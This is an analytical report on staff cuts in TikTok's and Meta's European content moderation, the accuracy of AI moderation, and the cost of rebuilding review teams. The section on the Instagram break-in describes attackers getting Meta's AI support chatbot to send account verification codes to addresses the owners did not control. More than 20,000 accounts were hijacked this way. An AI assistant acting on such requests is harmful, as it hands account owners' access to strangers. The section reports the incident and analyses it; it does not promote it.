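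TikTok's accuracy figures don't narrow this range, because they concern videos it removed. Social Media Today reports that 97.6% of TikTok's automated enforcement decisions in Europe in late 2025 were confirmed as correct. TikTok (2026) also reports restoring fewer than 5% of removed videos. Both figures suggest that wrongful removals are rare, but a platform could achieve them by removing only the most obvious violations.

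Appeals Centre Europe, which settles disputes between users and platforms, provides some evidence about misses. Between April 2025 and March 2026, it overturned 83% of the TikTok decisions it reviewed to leave up reported hate speech, compared with 70% across all the platforms it covers, according to The Register's *EU moderation watchdog says social media giants hate taking down hate speech*. People brought these cases because they thought TikTok was wrong, so the 83% can't be converted into a recall figure, but it suggests that some hate speech stays up even after users report it.

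Comparing prevalence before and after the cuts would answer the question. TikTok would have people judge a random sample of views, including views of videos its software considered harmless, without knowing what the software had decided. An AI labeller could do most of the judging if people regularly checked it. TikTok had 6,354 moderators covering the EU in October 2024 and 3,738 in mid-2026, so it would be useful to compare those dates, ideally with separate results for each language and type of abuse. Estimating recall for the same dates would show whether any change came from TikTok's enforcement or from what users were posting.

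A large platform can make such measurements. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, Pinterest can typically detect a change of 5% to 6.5% in prevalence from one week to the next. TikTok would also have to keep the standard of judgment constant, because better reviewer training alone can raise measured prevalence, as it has at Meta. Pinterest periodically relabels older samples so that it can still compare them with new ones after its policies or instructions change.

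## Languages, local context and unusual cases at TikTok and Meta

Between October 2024 and mid-2026, TikTok cut the number of moderators covering the EU by 41%. After such a cut, the company could make fewer mistakes overall and still lose the ability to judge posts in Estonian, rumours about a regional election or a new kind of abuse. These cases are too few to have much effect on the overall error rate.

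### How an average hides a weak spot

Suppose a platform makes a million moderation decisions a day, and 95% of them concern familiar kinds of post in widely spoken languages. The other 5% are difficult because few people speak the language, the meaning depends on local politics, or the case is new. The platform then replaces its reviewers with software that is better than they were at the ordinary cases and much worse at the difficult ones.

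| | Error rate before | Error rate after | Mistakes a day before | Mistakes a day after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary cases (95%)** | 4% | 3% | 38,000 | 28,500 |
| **Difficult cases (5%)** | 6% | 18% | 3,000 | 9,000 |
| **All cases** | 4.1% | 3.75% | 41,000 | 37,500 |

The company can truthfully announce that it makes 8.5% fewer mistakes even though mistakes in difficult cases have tripled. There are 19 ordinary cases for every difficult one, so a one-point drop in the error rate for ordinary cases can hide a rise of up to 19 points for difficult ones. Failures in a single language are even easier to miss. If a language accounts for 0.25% of decisions, the software could get all of them wrong and add less than a quarter of a point to the overall error rate.

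Making 3,500 fewer mistakes a day is a real benefit, and a wrongful removal is just as annoying in English as in Estonian. But the platform could do better still by automating only the ordinary cases. The overall error rate would then be 3.15%, or 31,500 mistakes a day, and reviewers would handle only a twentieth of the decisions.

It is difficult to decide which cases to send to human reviewers. Sorting posts by language is easy, but software that fails to recognize a local insult may rate the post as harmless with high confidence.

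### Why the rare cases are vulnerable

A proportional cut can leave a small language team unable to cover the whole week. Keeping one moderator on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week, so a language needs about five people working 40 hours each, however few reports it gets. If a company cuts a team of 500 by 41%, the remaining 295 take longer to answer reports. The same cut leaves a team of five with three people, who can cover at most 120 hours, so nobody is there to read an urgent post during the other 48. Managers could exempt small teams, but these look the least efficient because their members spend more time waiting for work.

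Judging a post may require local knowledge as well as the language. *Rapariga* means "girl" in Portugal but is an insult meaning "prostitute" in much of Brazil. A reviewer from either country would probably know how people there use it. A modern language model can recognize both meanings, but it has to infer where the writer comes from and whom the post is about. It also needs information about events since its training, such as a scandal that has just turned a politician's nickname into a slur.

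Meta says its newer systems can adapt to regional code words, slang, emoji meanings and niche subcultures. This is plausible because engineers can give a language model a new instruction in minutes, whereas they had to retrain older classifiers. But someone still has to notice the new usage and explain it correctly.

Automation may well help people whose languages had no reviewers. Meta previously covered about 80 languages, so even a mediocre model could improve moderation for speakers of the others. APC, which opposes Meta's cuts, acknowledges that chronic understaffing, inconsistent enforcement and slow appeals were already common in markets with little influence over the company. People have the most to lose if their language had a competent review team but contributes too few posts to affect the global average.

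New kinds of case pose a different problem because there are no past decisions to copy. A model trained on reviewers' old decisions may treat a new case like the most similar old one. An inexperienced reviewer may do the same, but one who is unsure can escalate the case to a specialist. Software can also escalate doubtful cases if it can detect when its decisions are uncertain and the company still employs the specialist.

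### Where TikTok's work went

TikTok's cuts in Europe affected both moderators and the specialists who advised them. The table lists the main announcements made after the British one in October 2024, plus a Dutch announcement from the same year.

| Office | Announced | Jobs at risk | Destination of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Netherlands** | 2024 | About 300 | Unclear |
| **Dublin** | March 2025 | About 300 | Unclear |
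| **Berlin** | July 2025 | 150 in trust and safety | AI or outside contractors |
| **London** | August 2025 | 300 to more than 400 | Unclear; unions blamed AI |
| **Dublin** | July 2026 | 667, partly offset by about 320 new posts | AI, other regional offices and new specialist posts |

The Berlin figures come from Eurofound's *TikTok, Internal restructuring in Germany* (2025), a factsheet by an EU agency that tracks large layoffs. TikTok employed 400 people in Berlin, so the planned trust and safety cuts alone amounted to more than a third of the office. Eurofound dates the Dutch cut to 2024, whereas Israel (2026), in *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa*, places it only weeks before the London one. Israel puts the London cut at 300 people, while the Trades Union Congress puts it at over 400 in *Unions and online safety campaigners call on MPs*.

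What a platform loses depends on where the work goes. If it goes to a contractor abroad, a person still decides each case and may speak the language perfectly, but may not follow local politics or know whom to ask at TikTok. If it goes to software, most cases never reach a person. Berlin's staff faced both possibilities, but TikTok doesn't appear to have published how the work was divided, so readers can't tell from the published layoffs how much of it AI took over.

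These cuts also account for only part of the fall in moderators. TikTok had 2,616 fewer moderators covering the EU in mid-2026 than in October 2024. The Dutch, German and British cuts and the first Dublin round total about 1,150 jobs, and some of those weren't moderation jobs or may have been cut before October 2024. The second Dublin round wasn't due to finish until the end of August 2026. Unless TikTok changed how it counts moderators, most of the decline happened elsewhere, probably at contractors whose layoffs got less attention.

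The second Dublin round is the most likely to affect unusual cases. According to Israel, the office's trust and safety teams handle policy and safety for Europe, the Middle East and Latin America. In an open letter, the staff's union listed the people at risk as those who write the rules, experts in particular languages and markets, and specialists in child abuse, violent extremism and self-harm. Escalated cases would normally go to these people. The union wanted to save its members' jobs, so it had reason to emphasize their importance, but its description of their work is specific.

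TikTok also planned to move quality assurance from Dublin to other regional hubs, according to the Irish Examiner's *Loss of up to 300 Irish jobs at TikTok*. A larger central team could recheck decisions more consistently, but a checker who doesn't know the local context may approve the first reviewer's mistake.

TikTok says it needs fewer people doing routine review and more experts. Net Influencer quotes a spokesperson promising "hundreds of new specialist roles" in Dublin, and the company said it was shifting resources towards work that requires judgment. If it fills those posts with people who know the languages and regions, the office could get better at difficult cases. However, the Irish Times' *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin* (2026) reported that about 300 workers were still expected to leave overall. Whether judgment improves depends on which specialists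 leave and which arrive, which the totals don't show.

### What Meta cut

Meta's largest known cut to its European moderation was at a contractor. Telus, a Canadian company, had reviewed posts for Meta in Barcelona since 2018, in Spanish, Catalan, French, Dutch, Hebrew and Portuguese. In 2025 Meta ended the contract and Telus laid off 2,062 people, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026).

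A small union, FIST, later asked a court to cancel the layoffs, alleging retaliation against workers who had asserted their rights. More than half of the workers had begun legal action over pay that varied with the language they worked in. Lawyers for Meta and Telus answered that the decision was economic and that the two companies had an ordinary commercial relationship. The court had not ruled by mid-September 2026.

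It isn't clear who took over the six languages. Meta announced its more advanced AI systems only in March 2026, though it was already using language models for some moderation in 2025. FIST said Telus still offered services elsewhere in Europe, so some of the work may have gone to other reviewers.

Another contractor, Covalen, employed 2,000 people in Ireland on moderation and AI training for Meta. It made about 300 of them redundant in a first round, according to Eurofound's *Covalen, Internal restructuring in Ireland* (2025). In April 2026 it put another 720 jobs at risk. The Journal, an Irish news site, reported that over 500 of these were in AI annotation and the rest were in moderation, quality analysis and management. Cutting these jobs would reduce both the supply of labels and the number of people reviewing posts.

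Meta followed with its own layoffs on 20 May, cutting about 8,000 jobs worldwide and moving another 7,000 staff into AI-related roles, according to Eurofound's *Meta, Internal restructuring in Ireland* (2026). In Ireland it planned to cut 350 of about 1,800 jobs. These figures cover every department, and there is no published count of the moderators or language specialists among them. By August, Israel described hundreds of layoffs at the two companies across Ireland and Spain, with some of the work moving to cheaper countries.

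Meta's target for AI moderation covers only certain types of content, so it is more limited than some headlines implied. heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), summarizing a Financial Times report, explains that language models had replaced half of all requests for human review, and that Meta wanted them to handle 90% of tasks for those types of content by the end of 2026. This target could be sensible for spam but reckless for political speech, so which types Meta includes matters more than the 90% figure.

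Meta had considered much deeper cuts. *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), a Reuters investigation that drew on internal documents, reports that executives had explored shrinking many teams by as much as 60%, with one wave of layoffs in May and another in November. Meta went ahead with the first wave but stopped planning the second. By then, employees were in open revolt, and internal data suggested that AI agents weren't delivering the productivity gains Meta had hoped for.

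This is evidence that Meta's executives overestimated how quickly AI could replace staff in general. It is only weak evidence about moderation, because deciding whether a post breaks a rule is a much narrower task than the office work those agents were supposed to do. Cancelling the November wave didn't bring back the people who had already left.

### Staff with nobody to escalate to

In November 2026, several Meta employees described the results to The Guardian. One said moderation now ran on "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff (Heer, 2026, *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*). Employees also said the AI systems handled nuance poorly, especially in languages other than English, and removed posts that should have stayed up.

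The most useful testimony concerns escalation. In *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, Harrison Dupré (2026) reports that one employee repeatedly tried to contact certain teams about a problem before learning that they no longer existed. Another said that even people who knew someone at Meta found it very difficult to reach anyone who could help with a highly nuanced case. Some Meta staff apparently had the same trouble inside the company that outside researchers had with Twitter in 2023, when they couldn't find a contact in trust and safety.

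Disbanding a team that reviewed few posts may have little effect on average accuracy. But its members may have been the only people who knew how a rule applied to, say, a banned party's election symbols. Without them, a reviewer who recognizes a difficult case can only guess or leave it unresolved.

These are anonymous accounts from a few people at a company that had just laid off many of their colleagues. They are better evidence that some teams disappeared than that accuracy fell. An employee sees few cases, and those are unusual because people tend to contact staff about a decision when something has gone wrong.

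One outside count is consistent with this. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that the monitoring group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's services in 2025 and 657 in the first six months of 2026, about six times the earlier monthly rate. The count includes only takedowns the group learned about, so some of the increase could come from more people knowing that the group collects them. It also doesn't show how many of the accounts had broken Meta's rules.

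### Meta's accuracy claims

Meta denied that politics influences its decisions and said the same rules apply to everyone. It told The Guardian that, in its latest tests, the AI systems made 13% fewer mistakes on average than people when enforcing against violating content, and found 10% more actual violations. It also said users can appeal decisions they think are wrong.

These results are impressive if they are right. A moderation system can reduce wrongful removals by removing less, or catch more violations by removing more, but doing both at once requires more accurate decisions. The results are also consistent with Meta's earlier, larger gains on sexual solicitation, and Meta can test far more cases than any outsider.

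But these figures are averages, which can improve even while errors in some kinds of cases rise sharply. In the example above, a 13% reduction would lower the overall error rate from 4.1% to about 3.6%. That could happen even if the error rate for difficult cases rose from 6% to nearly 24%, as long as the rate for ordinary cases fell from 4% to 2.5%. Meta's employees and its spokesperson could both be right, because the employees were talking about nuanced cases and languages other than English.

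To settle the matter, Meta would have to publish several details of the tests:

- **What counts as a mistake.** The wording suggests wrongful removals, but it doesn't specify whether the 13% refers to their number or to their share of all removals.
- **How it chose the cases.** A test of missed violations needs a sample of unflagged posts too.
- **Which people it compared with the AI.** A contractor who has 20 seconds for a decision is easier to beat than a specialist in the relevant country.
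- **Results for each language and type of violation.** Each result needs the number of cases behind it, with wrongful removals and missed violations counted separately.
- **Which model it tested.** According to heise, Meta had used Google's Gemini for moderation but told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark.

The last detail matters because two models with similar averages can fail in different languages. Meta's two figures were already in heise's account of the plan, which became public in June. In November, the company gave the same figures as its latest results. The new model may have matched the old one exactly, or Meta may have repeated an earlier test. heise also reports internal criticism that Meta lacked adequate measures of performance, which Meta rejects.

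Testing each language separately wouldn't be very expensive, since 500 posts per language would be enough to reveal a large rise in errors. A random test of 10,000 posts would include only about 25 from a language with 0.25% of the volume. If the error rate in that language rose from 6% to 18%, the expected number of mistakes in those 25 posts would rise from 1.5 to 4.5, which could easily be chance. In 500 posts from that language, it would rise from 30 to 90, which would be unmistakable.

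Reviewing 500 posts in each of 80 languages would require 40,000 judgments, or about 333 hours of work at 30 seconds each. Having three people judge every post would take 1,000 hours, which would cost Meta very little compared with the billions it reportedly expects to save through AI moderation. Sampling each type of violation separately in every language would multiply the work, but Meta could start with the categories where mistakes do the most harm.

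Finding people who can supply the right answers is harder. Meta needs fluent reviewers who know the local context, and if it has dismissed the last experienced reviewer of a language, it has no one to supply reference labels for its test in that language. The past reviewer decisions that the language models learned from, including those made on appeal, can fill the gap for a while, but they won't cover next year's slang or politics.

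### A change of rules that blurs the comparison

Meta's published enforcement counts can't replace these tests, because the company changed what it was enforcing. In January 2025 it loosened some speech rules, including those on immigration and gender, and focused its automated detection on illegal and severe content. It would rely more on user reports for less serious violations. WYSU (2025), a US public radio station, described the changes as dismantling guardrails built up over years.

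If Meta removed fewer hateful posts in 2026 than in 2024, the cause could therefore be missing reviewers, more permissive rules or software that no longer scanned for them. A fall in wrongful removals would be just as ambiguous, because a platform that enforces fewer rules has fewer chances to remove posts by mistake, even if its judgment hasn't improved.

Prevalence is only a slightly better measure, because posts that the new rules allow no longer count as violations. In Meta's report for the first quarter of 2025, bullying rose from 0.06–0.07% of viewed content on Facebook to 0.07–0.08%, and violent and graphic content rose to about 0.09%, according to TechRound. Meta attributed part of the change to filter adjustments meant to reduce wrongful removals. Both increases came before the AI rollout of March 2026, so they are not evidence against the new systems. Meta could make prevalence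 comparable over time by relabelling old samples under the new rules, as Pinterest does.

### The Instagram break-in

In spring 2026, attackers took over Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support chatbot to send a verification code to an email address that didn't belong to the account's owner. The chatbot sent the code, and the attackers could then reset the password unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity. A measure of the chatbot's average performance could easily have hidden this failure.

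Whittaker (2026) reports in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, citing the company's official notice, that Meta notified at least 20,225 people. The break-ins lasted about seven weeks, from around 17 April until early June, when journalists published the method and Meta secured the chatbot. The average was roughly 400 accounts a day.

In its notice, Meta blamed a bug in a separate piece of code, which failed to check that the address belonged to the account. The company said the chatbot itself "functioned as intended". Meta disabled the chatbot, removed the code that had let it reset accounts, and began checking its other chatbots for the same fault.

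If Meta is right, this was an ordinary software bug rather than a lapse in the AI's judgment. But the chatbot gave anyone who asked a convenient way to exploit the bug. A human support worker might have questioned a request to send a code to an unfamiliar address, though con artists talk human workers into similar mistakes. No reset links should have gone to addresses not registered to the account, so a daily count of such links could have exposed the fault on the first day.

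Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) reported that new account hacks had fallen by more than 30% in a year, and that attempts to recover hacked accounts in the US and Canada had become over 30% more successful with the help of AI. Those improvements may be real, but an AI support system can help most people who lose their accounts and still contain a fault that lets thieves take over thousands of others.

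No evidence connects the break-in to staff cuts. Whittaker notes that it came to light soon after Meta's layoffs of 20 May, but the attacks began more than a month before them. The departures can't have created the fault, although they may have made it slower to find or fix.

### What European and British authorities can check

The EU's Digital Services Act gives outsiders one way to see differences between languages that a global average can hide. It requires the largest platforms to report every six months on their moderation staff, the staff's linguistic expertise and the accuracy of their automated systems, with staff numbers and accuracy broken down by official language. They must also report how many complaints they received about their decisions and how many decisions they reversed.

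The staff figures are most informative for small languages. A 41% cut in TikTok's EU moderators could be spread evenly across languages, or it could take a few from German and French and leave a smaller language without a working team. But the figures may count a moderator who works in two languages twice, and they don't show who works at night or knows a country's politics. They also omit languages that aren't official in the EU, such as Turkish and Arabic, which millions of people there speak. Of the six languages in Barcelona, they leave out Catalan and Hebrew.

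The accuracy figures have a similar weakness. The Act doesn't define accuracy, so a company could leave missed violations out of its calculation. Even with an average as high as TikTok's 97.6%, half the decisions in one language could be wrong if that language made up a small enough share of the total.

A rise in successful appeals can be a warning that moderation is getting worse, as it was at YouTube in 2020, but only if someone independent hears the appeals. If a platform's software wrongly removes a joke in Catalan and similar software then rejects the appeal, the reversal rate falls even as moderation gets worse. Meta says people will keep a key role in appeals over disabled accounts, but it hasn't made the same specific promise for ordinary posts.

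A fair comparison of decisions before and after a cut would need the number of appeals and reversals in each language and the share of appeals reviewed by people, but the Act doesn't require a breakdown of reversals by language. Outside dispute bodies provide an independent check, but they don't yet offer a comparison over time. Appeals Centre Europe's figure for TikTok's hate speech decisions covers a single year that includes the Berlin and London cuts, so it can't show whether decisions got worse after them.

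Britain is outside the Act, so scrutiny of the London cuts fell to Parliament and Ofcom. Union leaders and online safety campaigners wrote to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science and technology committee, urging MPs to investigate. In *Tiktok Moderator Redundancies “Union Busting” And “Putting Millions At Risk* (2025), the CWU accused TikTok of making the cuts to defeat a campaign for union recognition. The union therefore had its own grievance, but the campaigners who signed the letter were concerned about safety.

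TikTok has publicly defended its British cuts with totals. In 2024 it told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that it expected to spend $2 billion on trust and safety worldwide that year, and that software removed 80% of violating content. Neither figure shows whether a threat in Welsh or a false rumour about a council election would reach someone who understood it. MPs could ask TikTok for error rates by language and type of case from before and after August 2025, and for the number of people available to handle escalated cases in each. If TikTok declined, Ofcom could use its legal powers to demand the information.

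## How long it takes to rebuild a review team

If Ofcom found that TikTok no longer had anyone who could judge a threat in Welsh, TikTok would have to rebuild that capacity. How long this takes depends on how quickly an organization loses what its staff learned and how quickly new staff can learn it. No good measurements of either exist for content reviewers, and the best estimates come from studies of shipyards, an aircraft factory and ambulance companies.

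### How fast experience fades

Economists call this loss knowledge depreciation. Their standard model treats a firm's experience as a stock that drains and refills:

K(t) = λK(t−1) + q(t)

K(t) is this month's stock of useful experience, q(t) is the experience that staff gain this month, and λ (lambda) is the fraction of last month's stock that is still useful. For example, if a team reviews 100,000 cases a month and retains 75% of its experience from one month to the next, its stock levels off at 400,000 cases, because the 100,000 cases it gains each month then replace the quarter it loses. If the team stops work, about 3% of its stock (0.75¹²) is left after a year.

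The 75% figure comes from a 1990 study by Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple of the American shipyards that built Liberty ships, the standard cargo vessels of the Second World War. Such studies measure how much labour each ship took. If a yard's recent output predicts its productivity better than its total past output does, the yard appears to have lost some of what it had learned.

But a yard can also slow down because it has started building a different kind of ship. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, Thompson (2007) used National Archives records to account for changes in the product, and found rates of forgetting that were much lower and "may well be zero". According to kingcnut's *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, César Hidalgo, who studies how economies accumulate knowledge, puts Thompson's rate at 3% to 6% a month. At that rate, between 48% and 69% of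 the knowledge would remain after a year.

The shipyards may also have learned less than their output suggested. Thompson's *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* found that gains in output per worker at Calship, one of the largest yards, were closely associated with more equipment and lower quality. Ships became more likely to develop serious fractures. A study that credits all of a yard's gains to experience is likely to misjudge how much experience the yard later lost.

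C. Lanier Benkard's 2000 study of Lockheed's TriStar airliner estimated that about 61% of the firm's experience survived a year, or roughly 96% from one month to the next, which is closer to Thompson's figure. Benkard accounted for the switch to a new version of the plane, which may partly explain why his estimate is much higher than the 1990 one.

### Ambulance crews as a closer match

Ambulance work is a closer model for review work than shipyard work is, because reviewers judge one case after another and don't repeat a physical task as welders do. Ambulance crews deal with unpredictable cases under time pressure, and their job is stressful, badly paid and hard to keep people in.

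*On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* (David and Brachet, 2011) analyzed about 140,000 ambulance calls to injured people in Mississippi between 2001 and 2005. It measured performance by the time from the start of a call to the patient's arrival at hospital, which averaged 36 minutes. Ambulance companies kept about 70% of their experience from one quarter to the next, so roughly 25% remained after a year.

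Because the records identified individual paramedics, David and Brachet could separate forgetting by people who stayed from the loss of people who left. After a quarter, a company kept 77% of its stayers' past experience but only 37% of its leavers'. It presumably kept some of the leavers' experience because they had taught their colleagues or improved its routines. At those rates, a company would keep 35% and 2% after a year. If a newcomer with no experience replaced the average paramedic, turnover would account for about 62% of all forgetting.

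These figures describe experience, and performance falls much less. Paramedics with 50% more experience completed a call about 40 seconds faster. If the same relationship holds in reverse, losing three quarters of their experience would make them only about two minutes slower on a 36-minute call. Two minutes can matter a great deal to a bleeding patient, but the ambulance service would still function.

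David and Brachet cite earlier research showing that people lose speed more readily than accuracy, and lose the most skill on tasks with a fixed sequence of steps. This suggests that reviewers' judgment may last longer than the factory and ambulance figures imply. But reviewers' knowledge can go out of date when slang, politics and the platform's rules change. There's no good way to tell which effect is larger.

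Companies that are automating can also cite David and Brachet's point that new technology can make old experience obsolete, in which case losing the people who had it does less harm. A company that now uses language models has little use for a reviewer's knowledge of a 2020 classifier's quirks, but it needs people who know which nicknames are insults in Lisbon as much as before.

### Why slow forgetting makes a team harder to replace

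The same model gives a rough estimate of how long rebuilding takes. If a company replaces its whole team with beginners who handle as many cases as the old team did, the new team's stock after t months is 1 − λᵗ of the old level.

| Source of the estimate | Experience left after a year without work | Time for a new team to reach 90% of the old level |
|---|---|---|
| **Wartime shipyards, 1990 estimate** | 3% | 8 months |
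| **Ambulance companies** | 24% | 19 months |
| **Wartime shipyards, later estimate** | 48–69% | 3 to 6 years |
| **Aircraft factory** | 61% | Nearly 5 years |

A new review team matches the old one sooner when experience fades quickly. If it fades within months, most of what the old team knew was recent, and newcomers soon know as much. They need years to catch up when experience lasts for years, because the old team had accumulated years of it. A manager who thinks reviewers' knowledge soon goes stale therefore has a reasonable argument that dismissing them does no lasting harm.

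The times in the table are rough guides. The model assumes that beginners handle a full caseload from their first day, so recruiting and training would add to these times. It also treats every case as equally instructive, although a reviewer may learn more from one unusual case than from a hundred ordinary ones. But the ambulance figures suggest that a new team may not need 90% of the old team's experience to do an adequate job.

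### Fogbank and the limits of written records

The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi considered a more extreme loss in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They argued that if countries stopped designing nuclear weapons and the designers had nobody to teach, the weapons would in a qualified sense be uninvented. Anyone who wanted them again would have to do something closer to inventing them than copying them.

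Part of their evidence was that designers relied on judgment they hadn't put into documents or software. American design programs ran to as many as a million lines of code, but designers at the two main weapons laboratories insisted that human judgment was still necessary, according to The Independent. Iraq bought a good deal of equipment but still needed time to learn to use it, and had not solved all its problems by the end of the Gulf War.

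In 2000, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American nuclear weapons, decided to resume making Fogbank, a classified material it needed for the W76 warhead. In a 2009 report, GAO, the US government's audit office, found that the agency had kept few records of how it made Fogbank in the 1980s, and that almost everyone who knew how had retired or left. The agency had also dismantled the factory, except for a small pilot plant.

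The NNSA knew this was one of the biggest risks to the program. It allowed two years, starting in March 2005, to relearn the process in a new factory, but the factory opened about a year late. In March 2007 the final batches turned out to be faulty. The agency made the problem a priority for its laboratories and factories, but still delivered the first refurbished warhead a year late, in September 2008.

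GAO put the extra cost at $69 million:

- **$22 million** went on fixing Fogbank production.
- **$23 million** went on developing a substitute material.
- **$24 million** went on keeping the warhead assembly plant on standby for a year, which included maintaining its technicians' skills.

More than a third of the cost therefore came from keeping another group of workers and their plant ready while the Fogbank team relearned its job. A platform could face a similar cost if it had to pay moderators to wait while engineers rebuilt a broken reporting tool.

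The agency disputed that it had forgotten how to make Fogbank. It described the trouble as normal for any new production line, but admitted that the departure of experienced staff had complicated the work, in a reply that appears in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009). But Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed the warhead, reported in its journal that the agency had lost virtually all its institutional knowledge of Fogbank, according to The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*.

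GAO also blamed poor management. The nuclear weapons agency had set an unrealistic construction schedule, argued with its contractor over safety rules and cut short its experiments at the pilot plant. The factory opened a year late, which almost exactly matches the delay in delivering the warhead. The agency said it had been making good Fogbank since spring 2008, about two years after the factory opened. It had originally allowed that much time, so lost knowledge may explain why relearning took two years better than it explains the missed deadline.

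Los Alamos traced the faulty batches to a missing impurity in one of the ingredients. The old process had depended on the impurity without anyone realizing, and the new factory's thorough purification removed it. Bringing back the original workers might not have solved the problem, because they hadn't known the impurity mattered either. Keeping the old production line running would have avoided it.

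The agency had kept so few documents about Fogbank that the case is at least as good an argument for writing things down as for the usual conclusion that documents can't preserve a skill. Review teams have more to work from, because a platform's records contain millions of past decisions. Newcomers can practise on old cases and see at once whether they agree with experienced reviewers, whereas the Fogbank engineers had to make a batch and test it. But the records may not include the reasons for the decisions, and newcomers can't learn this year's slang from old cases.

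### The steps in rebuilding

A company can buy some parts of a review team quickly and has to wait for others.

With enough money, a company can recruit reviewers quickly, even on a large scale. Facebook had about 4,500 content reviewers in May 2017 and about 15,000 by the end of 2018, many of them employed by contractors that could recruit in several countries at once. Specialists take longer to find because fewer people are qualified. A company also needs time to check the background of anyone who will see private messages or images of child abuse.

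Formal training takes weeks. Ellen Silver, then a Facebook vice-president, wrote in July 2018 that new reviewers received at least 80 hours with a live instructor and then practised on a replica of the review system. The Verge's 2019 investigation of a Facebook contractor in Phoenix described a course of about three and a half weeks.

Newcomers then practice under supervision, deciding real cases while someone experienced checks their work. This is probably the slowest step for difficult cases, and the least documented. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to describe the training they give moderators, but not to report how long a recruit takes to become as accurate as an experienced colleague, which would be more useful to know than the length of the course.

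Round-the-clock coverage in one language takes about five people. The company also needs a senior reviewer fluent in that language to check the newcomers' decisions. If no such reviewer is left, the company has to hire one first or borrow one from a contractor.

A new review team has to rebuild relationships with outside researchers, charities and police forces. These groups need to know whom to call, and the company needs to know which warnings to trust. The company can publish a new email address in a day, but replacing a working relationship of several years, like the one Twitter's staff had with the Stanford Internet Observatory, takes longer. The outside group may also have shrunk, as the Observatory did in 2024.

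The wages for rebuilding a team are modest. If 100 recruits needed three months to become useful, paying them for that period would cost about £600,000 at the 2022 British wage of £2,000 a month, or about £70,000 at the lowest Colombian wage. These sums exclude recruiters, instructors, equipment and management, but even several times as much would be small for a company that expects to save billions. The greater harm comes from what goes wrong on the platform during the months before the team is ready.

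Keeping a small team is cheap. Five moderators paid £2,000 a month each cost £120,000 a year. A team that size for each of 80 languages would cost £9.6 million a year, still far less than Meta reportedly expects to save.

### Rehiring at Facebook and X

Facebook's expansion in 2017 and 2018 shows how fast a rich company can add reviewers. Mark Zuckerberg announced the first 3,000 extra reviewers in May 2017, after users had broadcast killings and suicides on its live video service. That autumn, under pressure over Russian interference in the 2016 election, the company promised to double its safety and security staff from 10,000 to 20,000 by the end of 2018. It ended up with about 30,000, roughly half of them reviewers.

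It's less clear how good the new reviewers were. Zuckerberg wrote in November 2018 that review teams made the wrong call in more than one in ten cases, depending on the type of content. There is no comparable figure from before the expansion, so it's not known whether the new staff's inexperience was the reason. Experienced reviewers would also make mistakes when the rules are difficult and they have little time to decide.

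Facebook was also expanding an existing team. Its 4,500 reviewers could train recruits and check their decisions, and it still had its policy staff and engineers. A company that has dismissed most of its experienced people would probably take longer to go from 4,500 reviewers to 15,000, even with the same budget.

The Trending editors are a closer example of dismissal followed by rehiring. Facebook dismissed them in August 2016 and began recruiting a small team of journalists for its news tab in August 2019. It launched the tab to a test group of users that October. For almost all of those three years, Facebook didn't want editors. Once it did, it needed a couple of months to hire people who already had the general skill. The new team wasn't restoring the old operation, though, because the news tab was a different product with its own software.

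X's January 2024 plan to hire 100 moderators in Austin, who would focus particularly on child sexual exploitation, is harder to assess. X doesn't appear to have published how many it hired, how experienced they were or whether the center reached its planned size.

X's total capacity still appeared to be shrinking. In May 2024 the European Commission noted that X had cut its moderation team by almost 20% since its October 2023 report and reduced its coverage of official EU languages from 11 to 7. X may have been concentrating on child safety while cutting elsewhere, which would be defensible, but moderators in Texas don't replace reviewers who know the languages it dropped.

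### Whether suspended teams come back faster

A company can presumably recover faster if it sends reviewers home than if it dismisses them. The recoveries at Instagram and YouTube after the pandemic began are the main evidence from platforms.

| Case | What happened to the staff | When people returned | What is known about the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Facebook and Instagram, 2020** | Sent home but largely kept on | Gradually, over several months | Instagram's self-injury removals recovered within a quarter |
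| **YouTube, 2020** | Taken off much of the work but kept on | After about six months | Unclear |
| **Facebook Trending, 2016** | Dismissed | Facebook hired other editors three years later | A different product |
| **X, 2022 to 2023** | Dismissed or resigned | X announced new hiring after 15 months | Unclear |

The suspended teams returned much sooner, but this comparison can make rehiring look slower than it needs to be. Facebook and YouTube sent people home because of the pandemic and wanted them back. Facebook dismissed the Trending editors, and Musk cut Twitter's staff, because each thought the company could do without them. The long gaps therefore mostly reflect what managers wanted. None of these cases shows how long a company takes to recover when it dismisses a team, regrets it immediately and tries hard to rebuild.

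It is also unclear how much returning reviewers contributed to the 2020 recoveries. Rosen reported in November that some of Facebook's enforcement figures had returned to pre-pandemic levels, but the company still had fewer reviewers available than usual. The return of experienced reviewers is still the most natural explanation for Instagram's self-injury figures, though better software may have helped.

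YouTube could bring its moderators back because they were still available, but they may not have been as good in September as they had been in March.

Laboratory evidence suggests that people forget some of what they have learned after a few months away from a task. Bailey (1989), in *Forgetting and the Learning Curve*, tested people after breaks of up to 114 days and found that how much they forgot depended on how much they had learned and how long they had been away. Many of Facebook's reviewers had shorter breaks than that because they began working from home.

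The depreciation model gives a rough idea of the advantage of keeping people. After six months without work, a suspended team would have the same useful experience as a new team that had been working for:

- **about three weeks**, at the 1990 shipyard rate
- **about six months**, at the ambulance rate
- **about three years**, at the aircraft factory rate

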